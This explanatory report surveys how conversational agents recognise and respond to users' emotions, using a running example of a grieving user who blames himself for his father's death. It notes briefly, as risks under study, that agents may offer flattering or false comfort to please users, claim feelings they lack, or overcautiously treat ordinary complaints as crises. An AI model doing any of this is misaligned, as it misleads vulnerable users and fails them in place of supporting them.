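# Emotion and empathy in conversational agents: what human-like emotional dialogue requires

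## What emotional dialogue is and why agents were said to lack it

A conversational agent is a program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Examples include phone assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Emotional dialogue involves noticing what someone feels, such as grief or anger, working out why, and responding in a way that suits it. For most of the field's history, researchers thought agents were bad at this. Even so, surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults, and 13 percent of adolescents, have turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

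### Affect and emotion

*Affect*, the broadest term, covers any feeling state, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places both emotion and mood under it. Psychologists often describe affect on two scales. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and *arousal* is how activated or calm the person is. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003), the psychologist James Russell called the combination of the two *core affect* and treated it as central to every mood and emotion. A mood is not tied to any particular cause. An *emotion* begins when the person attributes the feeling to something, such as a death, an insult or a letter from a hospital. Russell added that people have no direct access to what changes their core affect, so the cause they name may be a guess.

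The two scales sort feelings coarsely. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review that builds on Russell's scheme, puts elation at high arousal and high pleasure, calm at low arousal and high pleasure, and sadness at low arousal and displeasure. Distress and anger both fall at high arousal and displeasure. Someone furious with a hospital and someone frantic about a parent inside it could therefore get the same scores, though they need different replies. Theorists also disagree about whether pleasant and unpleasant are ends of one scale or separate processes, as *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* notes. This disagreement matters when someone feels both grief and relief at the end of a long illness.

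### Empathy and its expression

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) divides empathy into three capacities. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person feels and why. *Emotional empathy* is sharing some of that feeling while still knowing that it is the other person's. *Motivational empathy* is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. A person can have some of these capacities without the others. A skilled interrogator, for example, may understand a suspect's feelings well without sharing them or caring about the suspect's welfare.

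Unlike these, *expressed empathy* is directly visible in a transcript. It is the words or tone that convey empathy, whatever the speaker feels. A friend who feels a great deal may write none of it, while a call-centre worker may just be reading "I'm so sorry to hear that" off a card. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways of expressing empathy in writing, including paraphrasing what the person said, validating a feeling, disclosing a similar experience and asking a question.

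Much of the argument about machine empathy arises because people use the word "empathy" for several of these things. The Association for Psychological Science's article describes work by the psychologist Mark Davis and his coauthors, who call this the "jingle fallacy," the assumption that two phenomena are the same because they share a name. In the technical literature, "affective empathy" is ambiguous in this way. Many researchers use it for what this report calls emotional empathy, but *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) uses it for producing a suitable response, which is much closer to expressed empathy.

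### The missing component

The first well-known program to hold something like an emotional conversation had no model of emotion in it. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT and published it in 1966. It played a therapist of the Rogerian school, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, applied a hand-written rule to the match, swapped or deleted some words and returned the result. The choice of role did much of the work. Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021), in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*, quote Weizenbaum's remark that such a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". Some users credited ELIZA with understanding even so. (PARRY, a program from 1971 that imitated a paranoid patient, did keep variables for fear and anger.)

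Later agents learn from text. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and it produces a reply by repeating that prediction. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as transcripts of good counselling, so that the model's output becomes more like them. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries something without an example to copy, receives a score called the *reward*, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The people who choose how to compute the reward therefore determine what the program learns to do.

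In their 2021 review, Patlan and colleagues found that agents that learned from text gave grammatical replies, but these were "often generic and non-specific", with "I don't know" and "OK" as typical examples. They reported a belief among scientists that an emotional component would help, and they expected uses in counselling and robotics. The proposals they surveyed mostly built emotion into reinforcement learning, for instance as an extra term in the reward.

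The idea that agents lacked emotion was more a hunch than a finding. This diagnosis treats dullness and coldness as the same fault, but a reply can be dull without being cold. The same review describes a way to reduce dullness that doesn't involve emotion, using a reward that penalises an agent for replies likely to lead to a stock response such as "I don't know".

Clay, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents*, gave a better reason for wanting it. People treat computers as social actors, a result that goes back to 1994, and they expect social manners from them. When an agent that seems human shows no sign of empathy, users may find it threatening, distrust it or hold back information. Clay and colleagues proposed five additions:

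- semantic memory, for facts about the world
- episodic memory, for what happened in earlier conversations
- working memory, for the exchange in progress
- emotional mimicry
- the ability to learn from experience

They wanted the emotional part to keep the agent's tone consistent across a conversation, instead of only reacting to the feeling in the latest message. They said they wanted users to *perceive* empathy, so their aim concerned expressed empathy. They had not yet built the combined system, so the proposal was untested.

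Researchers had built something narrower. *Empathetic Conversational Systems* (Raamkumar and Yang, 2022) reviewed 44 papers on agents designed to show empathy. In 23 of them, the system assigned the user's message to an emotion category, usually from a list of 32 that came with a popular dataset. None of the systems measured how strong the emotion was or kept a model of the user.

### What later models overtook

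The complaint about bland replies did not last, and OpenAI's method for training InstructGPT, the basis of the first ChatGPT, helps explain why. As Clay and colleagues describe it, people wrote sample answers for the model to learn from, then marked which of its outputs they preferred. A second model learned to predict those preferences, and its predictions became the reward for training the first. A system trained on human preferences should write replies that people like.

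*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbot replies with those of doctors, nurses and other health staff. In 13 of the 15, raters judged the chatbot significantly more empathic. Across the 13 studies with usable figures, the chatbots' average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. However, the raters judged only text, and most were proxies for the patients.

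Health staff answering a stranger's question may not be trying very hard to sound kind. For a harder comparison, Gueorguieva and colleagues paid people with psychology degrees to answer Reddit posts as a close friend would, with the best empathic response they could give. Raters who did not know who had written each answer gave these an average of 3.71 out of 5, and gave three language models averages between 4.14 and 4.20. At least 97 percent of each model's replies were also specific enough to paraphrase something the person had written.

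Part of the old complaint still applies, because the models' replies had become specific to the user in wording but were still generic in structure. One sequence, which opens with paraphrase and validation and moves on to advice, fit 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and 40 percent of the human ones. Questions appeared in no more than 11 percent of any model's replies.

### What remains in dispute

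Expressed empathy, then, is no longer missing, at least in writing. The argument has moved to what stands behind it.

Experiments can test the part of that argument that concerns cognitive empathy. Bollepally and colleagues note that nobody knows whether empathic replies depend on an internal representation of the user's emotion or only on the statistics of sympathetic language. They trained a simple classifier to read one of ten emotions off the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The classifier was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 54.6 percent for a classifier that used only word frequencies. So the model carries information about emotion beyond the vocabulary of the message, but the margin is modest, and the classifier's success does not prove that the model uses this information when it writes.

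Emotional and motivational empathy are harder to test. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on emotional empathy. The low score is hard to interpret because psychologists designed these tests for people, who have feelings to report.

Rubin and colleagues argue from principle that current AI is capable only of cognitive empathy. A model has no joy or sorrow to share, they say, so a reply that claims to share them is untruthful. On caring, they argue that human attention is scarce and empathy is tiring, so a person who gives both to someone shows that the recipient matters, whereas a model gives up nothing to reply and would reply the same way to the next user.

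In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) object to a similar case that Anat Perry, one of Rubin's coauthors, had made a year earlier. They argue that today's systems are the wrong measure of what artificial empathy could become. That may be right, but it doesn't refute the claim about present systems, and Rubin and colleagues had limited their own claim to AI "in its current form". The point about limited attention may apply to future machines too, since a machine with feelings could still have attention to spare for everyone.

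In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton offers a more modest explanation. A model averages over the ways a great many people have comforted each other, much as the average guess at a livestock fair comes close to the cow's weight. On this view, the empathy in the reply is real and human, and the machine has only compiled it. This explains the high ratings well, but is less useful for predicting whether a compiled reply will suit a particular person.

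### A message to answer

A user might write, "Dad died in March. If I had flown home sooner he would have lived. My brother hasn't answered me since. Anyway."

The writer does not name any feelings. Grief is easy to infer from the first sentence and guilt from the second, but the level of arousal is unclear, since the writer may be numb or in tears. A reply that only offers condolences misses the guilt.

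The second sentence also makes a causal claim that an agent cannot check. Whether an earlier flight would have saved him depends on what he died of, who knew, and what treatment was left. Agreeing would be cruel and might be false. The usual comfort, that the writer could have done nothing, is just as much a guess. Even "it makes sense that you feel guilty" can sound like a judgment that the writer was at fault. A good reply responds to the guilt and either leaves the factual question open or asks what happened.

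The writer mentions the brother's silence but doesn't say what they want from him. Most readers will infer that the writer wants him to call, and perhaps hopes he doesn't blame them. Those readers could be wrong, and the writer may be angry with him. Replying with five tips for mending family relationships would presume too much, but not mentioning the brother would ignore what may be the most painful part of the message.

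The person then says "Anyway", perhaps to close the subject, to cover embarrassment at having said so much, or to test whether anyone wants to hear more. A string of questions would be wrong if they want to stop, as would a change of subject if they hope to be asked.

A script like ELIZA's might respond to the word "brother" with "Tell me more about your family". That is not a bad reply, but the script would give the same one to someone with bad news about a brother and to someone whose brother had just got married.

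To do better deliberately, an agent has to recognise the guilt and work out what it is about, then choose between asking, comforting, advising and saying very little. On a voice call it needs the right tone and pauses, and over a year it needs to remember why March matters to the person. Whether it needs emotion-like states of its own to do this is an open question, as is whether rewards computed from people's emotions would teach it to support them or only to please them. Testing the agent takes more than rating how kind one reply sounds. An agent that passes may also create new problems. A warmer agent may be more likely to agree that the earlier flight would have saved him, and a person who feels understood may come to believe that the agent is grieving too.

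## Recognising what the user feels and why

Before an agent can answer the message about the father's death, it needs some record of what the writer feels. The form of that record matters because the agent can respond only to distinctions the record includes. Designers choose among emotion categories, valence and arousal scores, and free description.

### Labels, scores and descriptions

A category system labels a message with a word from a fixed list. If the system allows only one word, it has to label this message either "sad" or "guilty". With "sad", the agent will probably offer condolences and miss the self-blame, while with "guilty" it may leave out the condolences. Allowing several words solves this problem, but the labels still don't record what the user feels guilty about.

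Valence and arousal scores show degree and change better than categories do. They can show a mood sinking over ten messages that would all be labelled "sad". But grief, guilt and hurt are all very unpleasant, so the message about the father comes out as little more than "strongly negative", and its arousal score would be a guess.

In a free description, a model writes its reading of the user in ordinary language: "Grieving. Blames themselves for not flying home sooner. Troubled by the brother's silence, unclear how. May want to drop the subject." This format keeps the most detail but is the hardest to score, since two accurate descriptions may share few words. It also presents facts and guesses with the same confidence. "Wants the brother to call" would look as certain as "father died in March", although, of the two, the message mentions only the death.

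Some recent systems store emotion in several forms at once. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that keeps a valence score, an arousal score and an emotion category from turn to turn, together with the person's beliefs, desires and intentions. In the running example, such a system could store the label "guilty" along with its explanation, the belief that an earlier flight would have saved the father.

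### EmpatheticDialogues

The 32 emotion categories common in early work on empathetic agents come from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations of four to eight messages each. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues introduced the collection in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018). They hired 810 American crowd workers, who each picked an emotion word and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. The workers then chatted in pairs. One told their story, and the other responded without seeing the emotion word or the description. To get enough examples of every emotion, the team steered workers towards the words that others had chosen least.

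The labels are surprised, excited, angry, proud, sad, annoyed, grateful, lonely, afraid, terrified, guilty, impressed, disgusted, hopeful, confident, furious, anxious, anticipating, joyful, nostalgic, disappointed, prepared, jealous, content, devastated, embarrassed, caring, sentimental, trusting, ashamed, apprehensive and faithful.

At least five of these could fit the running example: sad, devastated, guilty, ashamed and lonely. Some of them are hard to tell apart by vocabulary. The three content words that speakers used most were "bad", "feel" and "felt" for both "guilty" and "ashamed".

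Human raters found models that learned from the dataset more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversations. But feelings are easier to recognise in the dataset than in real life. Unlike a user whose father has died, the workers started from an emotion word and wrote a story to fit it, so most stories have one main feeling and make it fairly plain.

### Tests with an answer key

Language models do very well on psychologists' tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and ran each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original validation studies, many of them undergraduates.

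Two of the five tests measure understanding of emotions, and the other three measure knowledge of what to do about them. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models scored 78 percent on this test and people scored 60 percent. The other understanding test is about people who feel two emotions together or in quick succession. The models scored 85 percent on it and people scored 67 percent.

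The items of these two tests are available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. A further experiment makes simple recall a less likely explanation. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave old and new versions to 467 people, who found them equally difficult overall. Raters judged that 88 percent of the new scenarios did not closely match any original one. But the quality was uneven. People scored 68 percent on the original test of mixed emotions and 47 percent on ChatGPT's version, which had several items where few people chose the "correct" answer.

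These tests leave out much of what makes recognition hard. A narrator supplies the relevant facts, including that the supervisor was unpleasant, and the right answer is always among the options. A test item based on the running example might read: "Sam's father has died. Sam believes that an earlier flight would have saved him. Sam most likely feels (a) pride, (b) guilt, (c) hope." Answering this is much easier than noticing the guilt in a short message that moves on to a brother and ends with "Anyway". EmoBench, a benchmark made for language models, is harder. According to *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), its understanding items require the model to identify both what someone feels and why, and they cover subtle cues and reactions that depend on a person's beliefs and history.

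Models score lower when emotional cues are subtle. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 expert-written items, each in English and Chinese. Some items involve an apparent emotion, and others a hidden one that the character doesn't express openly. In English, the best score was 60 percent for apparent emotions, by GPT-5, and 38 percent for hidden ones, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the exact figures are dated, but every model did worse on hidden emotions in both languages.

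Good recognition did not guarantee good conversation either. GPT-5 came second of the nine on the items with an answer key, but in head-to-head comparisons of open-ended replies it came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Lv and colleagues say it briefly acknowledges a feeling, then offers a list of solutions.

### When the user supplies the answer

In most of these tests, the correct answer about what a character feels comes from a theory or a group of experts. Researchers can instead ask the person who had the feeling. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had eleven American adults hold 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, friends and hobbies. Participants could mark any turn where their mood shifted, using the 20 feeling words of a standard questionnaire. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations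 turn by turn and guessed what the participants had marked.

The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines *precision*, the share of guessed labels that were right, with *recall*, the share of the person's own labels that the model guessed. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.13 and 0.14. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses in valence and arousal, such as "jittery" for "nervous", the best model scored 0.28.

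Exact agreement on overlapping words is a harsh standard, and the questionnaire omits "sad", though it includes "guilty", "ashamed" and "distressed". More worryingly, all eleven models did worse with participants who had a mental health diagnosis. The average partial-credit score was 0.20 for them and 0.31 for the others. Only five participants reported a diagnosis, so the gap may come from how a few people express themselves. Giving the models each participant's psychological profile and starting mood did not raise most models' overall scores.

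Human readers are also bad at recognising what a writer feels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five models, all from before 2025, averaged an F1 of 0.40 against the writers' labels. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28.

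The models' advantage came entirely from recall. They identified half of the authors' labels, while the human readers more similar to the authors identified 29 percent, but 38 percent of the labels each group chose were right. For grief and sadness, these readers did as well as the models or better. When models and people both do badly, it is probably partly because the text doesn't show what the author felt, which a better model couldn't fix.

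### From appraisals to guilt

A correct label still doesn't explain why the user feels that way. According to *appraisal theory*, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, so the same event can produce different emotions. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, gives the example of the 2022 World Cup final, which Argentina won on penalties. The Argentinians appraised the result as getting something they badly wanted and felt joy, while the French appraised it as failing to get what they wanted and felt disappointment.

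Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins developed a version of the theory that many programmers have adopted. It is called the OCC model, after their initials, and has 22 emotion types. According to *AppraisalCloudPCT*, a computational model for robots that work with autistic people, emotions in OCC depend on whether an event is desirable, whether an action is praiseworthy, and whether the person likes or dislikes an object. Some emotions combine judgments of an event and an action.

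In the running example, the steps go like this:

1. The event is the father's death. The writer wanted him to live, so it is undesirable, and it has already happened. The result is distress, which in this case is grief.
2. The action is the writer's own failure to fly home sooner. It is blameworthy by some standard that the writer holds, such as being there when a parent is dying. As *Anticipatory and Anticipated Emotions in Regular and Non-regular Exercisers* summarises the model, blaming one's own action leads to shame.
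3. "He would have lived" connects the action to the event. OCC combines distress at an outcome with disapproval of one's own part in it to get *remorse*, which is close to what most people would call guilt here.

Changing one appraisal changes the emotion, even though the death stays the same.

| What the writer believes | Whose action caused it? | Likely emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing could have saved him | Nobody's | Grief |
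| He would have lived if I had flown home sooner | The writer's | Grief and guilt |
| He would have lived if the hospital had called me sooner | The hospital's | Grief and anger |

A program can compute the appraisals first and then derive emotions from them. *An Emotional Agent for Moral Impairment Rehabilitation in TBI Patients* describes an agent for people with traumatic brain injury that does this. It computes how desirable an event is for a character's goals, how blameworthy an action is by the character's moral standards, and how likely an outcome is, then applies rules to these values to derive emotions.

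The psychologist Klaus Scherer instead describes appraisal as a sequence of checks. A person checks whether an event is relevant to them, what it implies for their goals, whether they can cope with it, and how it fits their own and other people's standards. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists novelty, pleasantness, goal conduciveness and coping potential among the criteria. The father's death is relevant to the writer and defeats a goal that mattered a great deal to them. The writer believes they could have prevented it but can do nothing about it now. They feel guilty because, when they check what happened against their standards, they think they failed to do what they should have done.

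Ortony argues that an emotion is about the same thing as the appraisal behind it, so the grief is about the father and the guilt is about the flight. Knowing what an emotion is about gives an agent something to respond to.

Appraisal theory links the writer's emotion to why they think the brother is silent, but it can't supply that belief, and the message leaves it out. If they think he is being cruel, his silence will make them angry. If they think he blames them for the death, it may make them ashamed or afraid. If they think he is too upset to talk, they may mainly worry about him.

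### Affect control theory

*Affect control theory*, which the sociologist David Heise developed from the 1970s onwards, puts numbers on how badly an event fits a person's view of themselves and others. It starts from surveys in which people rate words such as "son", "father" and "neglect" on three scales: bad to good, weak to powerful, and quiet to lively. These ratings are the expected meanings. An event such as "the son neglects the father" leaves a new impression of both people and of the action. The *deflection* is the sum of the squared differences between expected and observed meanings:

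D = Σ (fᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is an expected rating and tᵢ is the matching rating after the event. The sum has nine terms, covering three scales each for the actor, the action and the person acted on.

The following example uses invented ratings and only the actor's three terms. Suppose the writer is a son, and "son" has expected ratings of 2 for goodness, 1 for power and 0.5 for liveliness. After "the son neglects his dying father", the impression of him is −1, 0 and 0.5. The deflection is (2 − (−1))² + (1 − 0)² + (0.5 − 0.5)² = 9 + 1 + 0 = 10. If he came to see the event as "the son arrives too late", the impression might be 1, 0 and 0.5, and the deflection would fall to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

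Deflection measures the misfit but not whether it is pleasant, since a son who unexpectedly becomes a hero also produces deflection. The theory also uses the direction of the change to predict the emotion. In the earlier example, the son seems less good and less powerful than a son should be, which fits guilt or shame.

According to the theory, people try to reduce deflection, either by acting or by seeing the event differently. This helps explain why false comfort is tempting. Telling the writer that an earlier flight would have made no difference lowers the deflection at once if he believes it, true or not, so an agent that only tried to minimise deflection would always say it.

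### EmoLLM

*An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* reports an early attempt to have a language model work through appraisals before it answers. GPT-3.5 answered items from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding with different prompts, one of which told it to appraise the situation first, and its performance depended on the prompt.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *EmoLLM* and trained a model to do this. The model works out the facts of the situation and what the user needs, then infers the user's appraisals from these. It infers an emotion from the appraisals, chooses a response strategy and writes the reply. In the running example, the facts would include the death and the brother's silence, and the appraisals would include the writer's belief that they were responsible. A suitable strategy might be to acknowledge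 the guilt without saying whether the flight would have mattered.

The team started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first trained it on emotional support conversations with added information about emotions, and on worked examples of appraisal that a larger model had written. Then they used reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated user. After each reply, the model predicted, from the user's perspective, how the reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions. A second model scored how plausible the prediction was. The second model also rewarded factual reliability and coherent reasoning, and penalised long reasoning about simple questions.

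To test the result, the researchers ran simulated conversations from 100 scenarios in each of four areas: emotional support, technical help, medical questions and academic peer review. The table gives the results for emotional support, where the scenarios came from EmpatheticDialogues. A conversation succeeds if the judge decides the user has reached a satisfactory emotional state.

| Condition | Success rate | Turns to success | User's final mood (1–5) | Empathic appropriateness (1–5) |
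|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7% | 3.03 | 4.58 | 3.84 |
| Original model, told to follow the appraisal steps | 91.0% | 2.41 | 4.67 | 4.10 |
| Trained without the appraisal steps | 86.4% | 2.06 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| Trained without the reward for predicting the user's reaction | 87.2% | 1.81 | 4.61 | 4.67 |
| Full EmoLLM | 92.1% | 1.87 | 4.86 | 4.92 |

The appraisal steps help on every measure. But the model trained without them improved from 3.84 to 4.57 on empathic appropriateness, so most of the gain on that measure came from other parts of the training. The steps seem to matter more for success, where the model trained without them did worse than the original. In technical help, a rival training method called PERM needed fewer turns than EmoLLM and left the simulated user in a slightly better mood.

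The first stage of training lowered factual accuracy on medical questions from 87.5 to 76.1 percent. The reinforcement learning, which rewarded accuracy directly, then raised it to 91.9 percent.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users and model judges. Zhang and colleagues also compared 100 sets of conversations by hand, without knowing which system had produced them, and EmoLLM ranked best on average in all four areas. But these evaluations don't show whether the inferred appraisals match what a real person thinks. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the written reasoning may not faithfully explain how the model reached its reply.

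### Irony, understatement and culture

Suppose the writer says a few messages later, "My brother's been a tower of strength." An agent that takes this literally will reply that it's glad the writer has his support. To catch the irony, it has to remember that the brother hasn't answered since the death. On a call, tone of voice might help. People miss irony too, and Li and colleagues cite earlier research on the difference between intended and perceived sarcasm. The brother may also have got in touch since the first message, so asking "Have you heard from him, then?" is safer than offering sympathy or congratulations.

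Understatement causes a different mistake. In one item from Lv and colleagues, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without suggesting any improvement. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. The models often mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. If the writer in the running example were furious but said "It's fine, I'm sure he's busy", an agent making the same error would comfort them as if they were hurt.

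Models can also overestimate how serious a message is. When a user complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday, several models in the same study rated the risk of a psychological crisis too high. In a conversation, a model that makes this mistake could respond to an ordinary complaint with a crisis hotline number.

Culture affects both how people express a feeling and the standards behind it. All nine models in that study recognised hidden emotions better in Chinese than in English, with GPT-5 scoring 58 percent in Chinese and 32 percent in English. The researchers attribute differences like this to culture and training data, but some cues may also have been lost in translation. In the running example, standards matter at least as much as expression. One family may see missing a father's death as bad luck, while another sees it as a serious failure of duty. An agent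 that assumes the first view will tell the writer there is nothing to feel guilty about, and the writer may conclude that it hasn't understood. Li and colleagues found that telling models the author's demographic group improved their guesses only marginally.

### Reading faces

On a video call, an agent could also look at the user's face, but researchers disagree about whether it can read emotions there. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence that people show anger, sadness and other common emotions through characteristic expressions. They found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, that they make the same face for other reasons, and that the patterns vary with culture and situation. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry.

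In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen and colleagues replied that the debate had concentrated too much on six emotions and a few stereotyped faces. They argued that people express many more states, and use the voice and body as well as the face. For *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen and another group of colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They reported that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations across the world. Barrett objected that the software had learned its categories from human raters, so the study showed how faces look to raters, not what the people in the videos felt.

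For a conversational agent, Barrett has the stronger case. An expression can be more common at weddings across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment. Ortony, working from appraisal theory, also concludes that facial expressions are typical of emotions but not necessary, since many mild emotions occur without them. If the writer smiled while saying "Anyway", software might label them happy and the agent might respond cheerfully, when the smile could just as easily be politeness or embarrassment.

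### When to ask

Asking is often the best way to find out what someone feels, but it makes the person do the explaining. It also sounds inattentive when the answer is obvious, as when an agent asks someone who has just written "Dad died in March" whether they are sad.

Asking makes sense when the plausible readings call for different replies and a wrong guess would hurt. With the brother's silence, for example, "What has it been like, not hearing from him?" lets the writer say whether they are angry, ashamed or worried, whereas "Are you angry with him?" suggests an answer.

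The guilt is clearer, so the agent can offer its reading, such as "It sounds as though you keep going back to that flight," and let the writer correct it. For "Anyway", it can let the writer choose whether to stop there or say more about him. If a message might mean that someone is in danger, the agent should ask directly, since a wrong guess in either direction could do harm.

The models that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied rarely asked questions. Even when a model does ask, the answer doesn't always establish why the user feels as they do, because people may only be guessing at the causes of their feelings, as Russell noted. A user might say that their brother's silence doesn't bother them, then realise a week later that it does.

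## Choosing how to respond

An agent may read the message about the father correctly and still not know what to say. It could ask about the father, say that such guilt is common, suggest a way to reach the brother, or take "Anyway" at face value and let the subject drop. Each reply would suit some people who might send that message, because people who feel the same things can need different help, depending on whether they want company or want their brother to answer.

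### Explore, comfort, act

Researchers call a type of conversational move a *support strategy*. A widely used list of strategies comes from ESConv, a dataset of 1,053 text conversations that Liu, Zheng and colleagues collected from crowd workers for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021). It had 330 citations by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field.

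Liu and colleagues adapted Clara Hill's three-stage theory of helping, in which the helper explores the problem with the person, leads them to a new insight, and then helps them decide what to do. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's feelings is risky for an inexperienced helper. In the running example, an insight might be that blaming oneself is easier than accepting that nobody could have helped, which could be true but still hurt a great deal coming from a stranger.

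The supporters in ESConv chose one of eight strategies before writing each message. The table shows the share of messages that used each strategy, and an invented example of each in reply to the message about the father.

| Strategy | Share | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 20.9% | "What do you remember about those last few days?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 5.9% | "So your dad died, and you've had nothing from your brother since." |
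| Reflection of feelings | 7.8% | "You sound weighed down by guilt about that flight." |
| Self-disclosure | 9.4% | "I missed my mother's death by a day, and I still think about it." |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1% | "It's clear how much he meant to you." |
| Providing suggestions | 15.6% | "You could send your brother a short message that doesn't need an answer." |
| Information | 6.1% | "Many people who lose a parent go over what they could have done differently." |
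| Others | 18.1% | "Thank you for telling me." |

Questions mainly serve exploration, while suggestions and information belong to the action stage. Self-disclosure is a problem for an agent because it has no life experiences, such as the death of a parent, to share. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that self-disclosure is common in peer support but discouraged by professional counselling norms. It appears in nearly one in ten of the supporter messages that a model trained on ESConv learns from.

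The dataset has other limits. Help-seekers picked their problem from five options (depression, a job crisis, a breakup, trouble with friends, academic pressure), which did not include bereavement, and guilt was not among the seven emotions. Their average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, but the team had used a fall in distress as one criterion for keeping a conversation, so the drop is weak evidence of how well the strategies work in general.

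### Three mechanisms of expressed empathy

A strategy label doesn't show how much empathy a reply conveys. "What happened?" and "Are you feeling alone right now?" are both questions, but the second shows more attention to the person. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, worked with clinical psychologists on a scale that captures this difference. It has three mechanisms:

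- *Emotional reactions* express warmth, compassion or concern.
- *Interpretations* communicate an understanding of what the person feels or has been through.
- *Explorations* ask about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't mentioned.

A reply scores 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each. To someone about to have an anxiety attack, "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction because it only hints at concern, while "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation, while "This must be terrifying" is strong because it specifies the feeling. Replies that contain only advice or facts score 0 on all three.

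Suppose one agent answers the message about the father with "Everything will be fine. Try writing your brother a letter." This reply scores 1 for emotional reaction and 0 for the other two mechanisms, a total of 1 out of 6. Another agent writes, "I feel so sad reading this. It must be awful to think that an earlier flight would have saved him. Are you feeling alone with it now?" This reply scores 2 on each mechanism, a total of 6.

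The second reply is clearly better, but it has problems that the score doesn't reflect. The agent claims a sadness it may not feel and presses for more from someone who seemed ready to stop. A quieter reply, such as "Do you want to talk about him, or leave it there?", would probably score 0 because Sharma and colleagues don't count an offer to talk as an exploration. The scale measures how much empathy a reply expresses, but people sometimes want less of it.

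Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to apply the scale and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer support network. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6. Replies with strong explorations received 47 percent more answers than replies with none, but 44 percent fewer likes. These are correlations, and searching questions may be more common under some kinds of posts than others. Still, they suggest caution in using likes to measure support, because an agent tuned to collect likes could learn to avoid the questions that keep a person talking.

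### When to start advising

In ESConv, supporters mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later, while reassurance took up a fairly constant share of their messages throughout. This pattern can't show that the order works, because the supporters had just passed a course that taught it. (The course also told them to be flexible about it.)

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that gives better evidence. They trained BlenderBot, a chatbot that is tiny by current standards, to choose a strategy before each reply. Every supporter message in the training data began with a marker for its strategy, so the model learned to predict the marker first and the words second:

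P(strategy, reply | conversation) = P(strategy | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, strategy)

A comparison version chose its strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as the human supporters, regardless of whether a strategy suited that point in the conversation.

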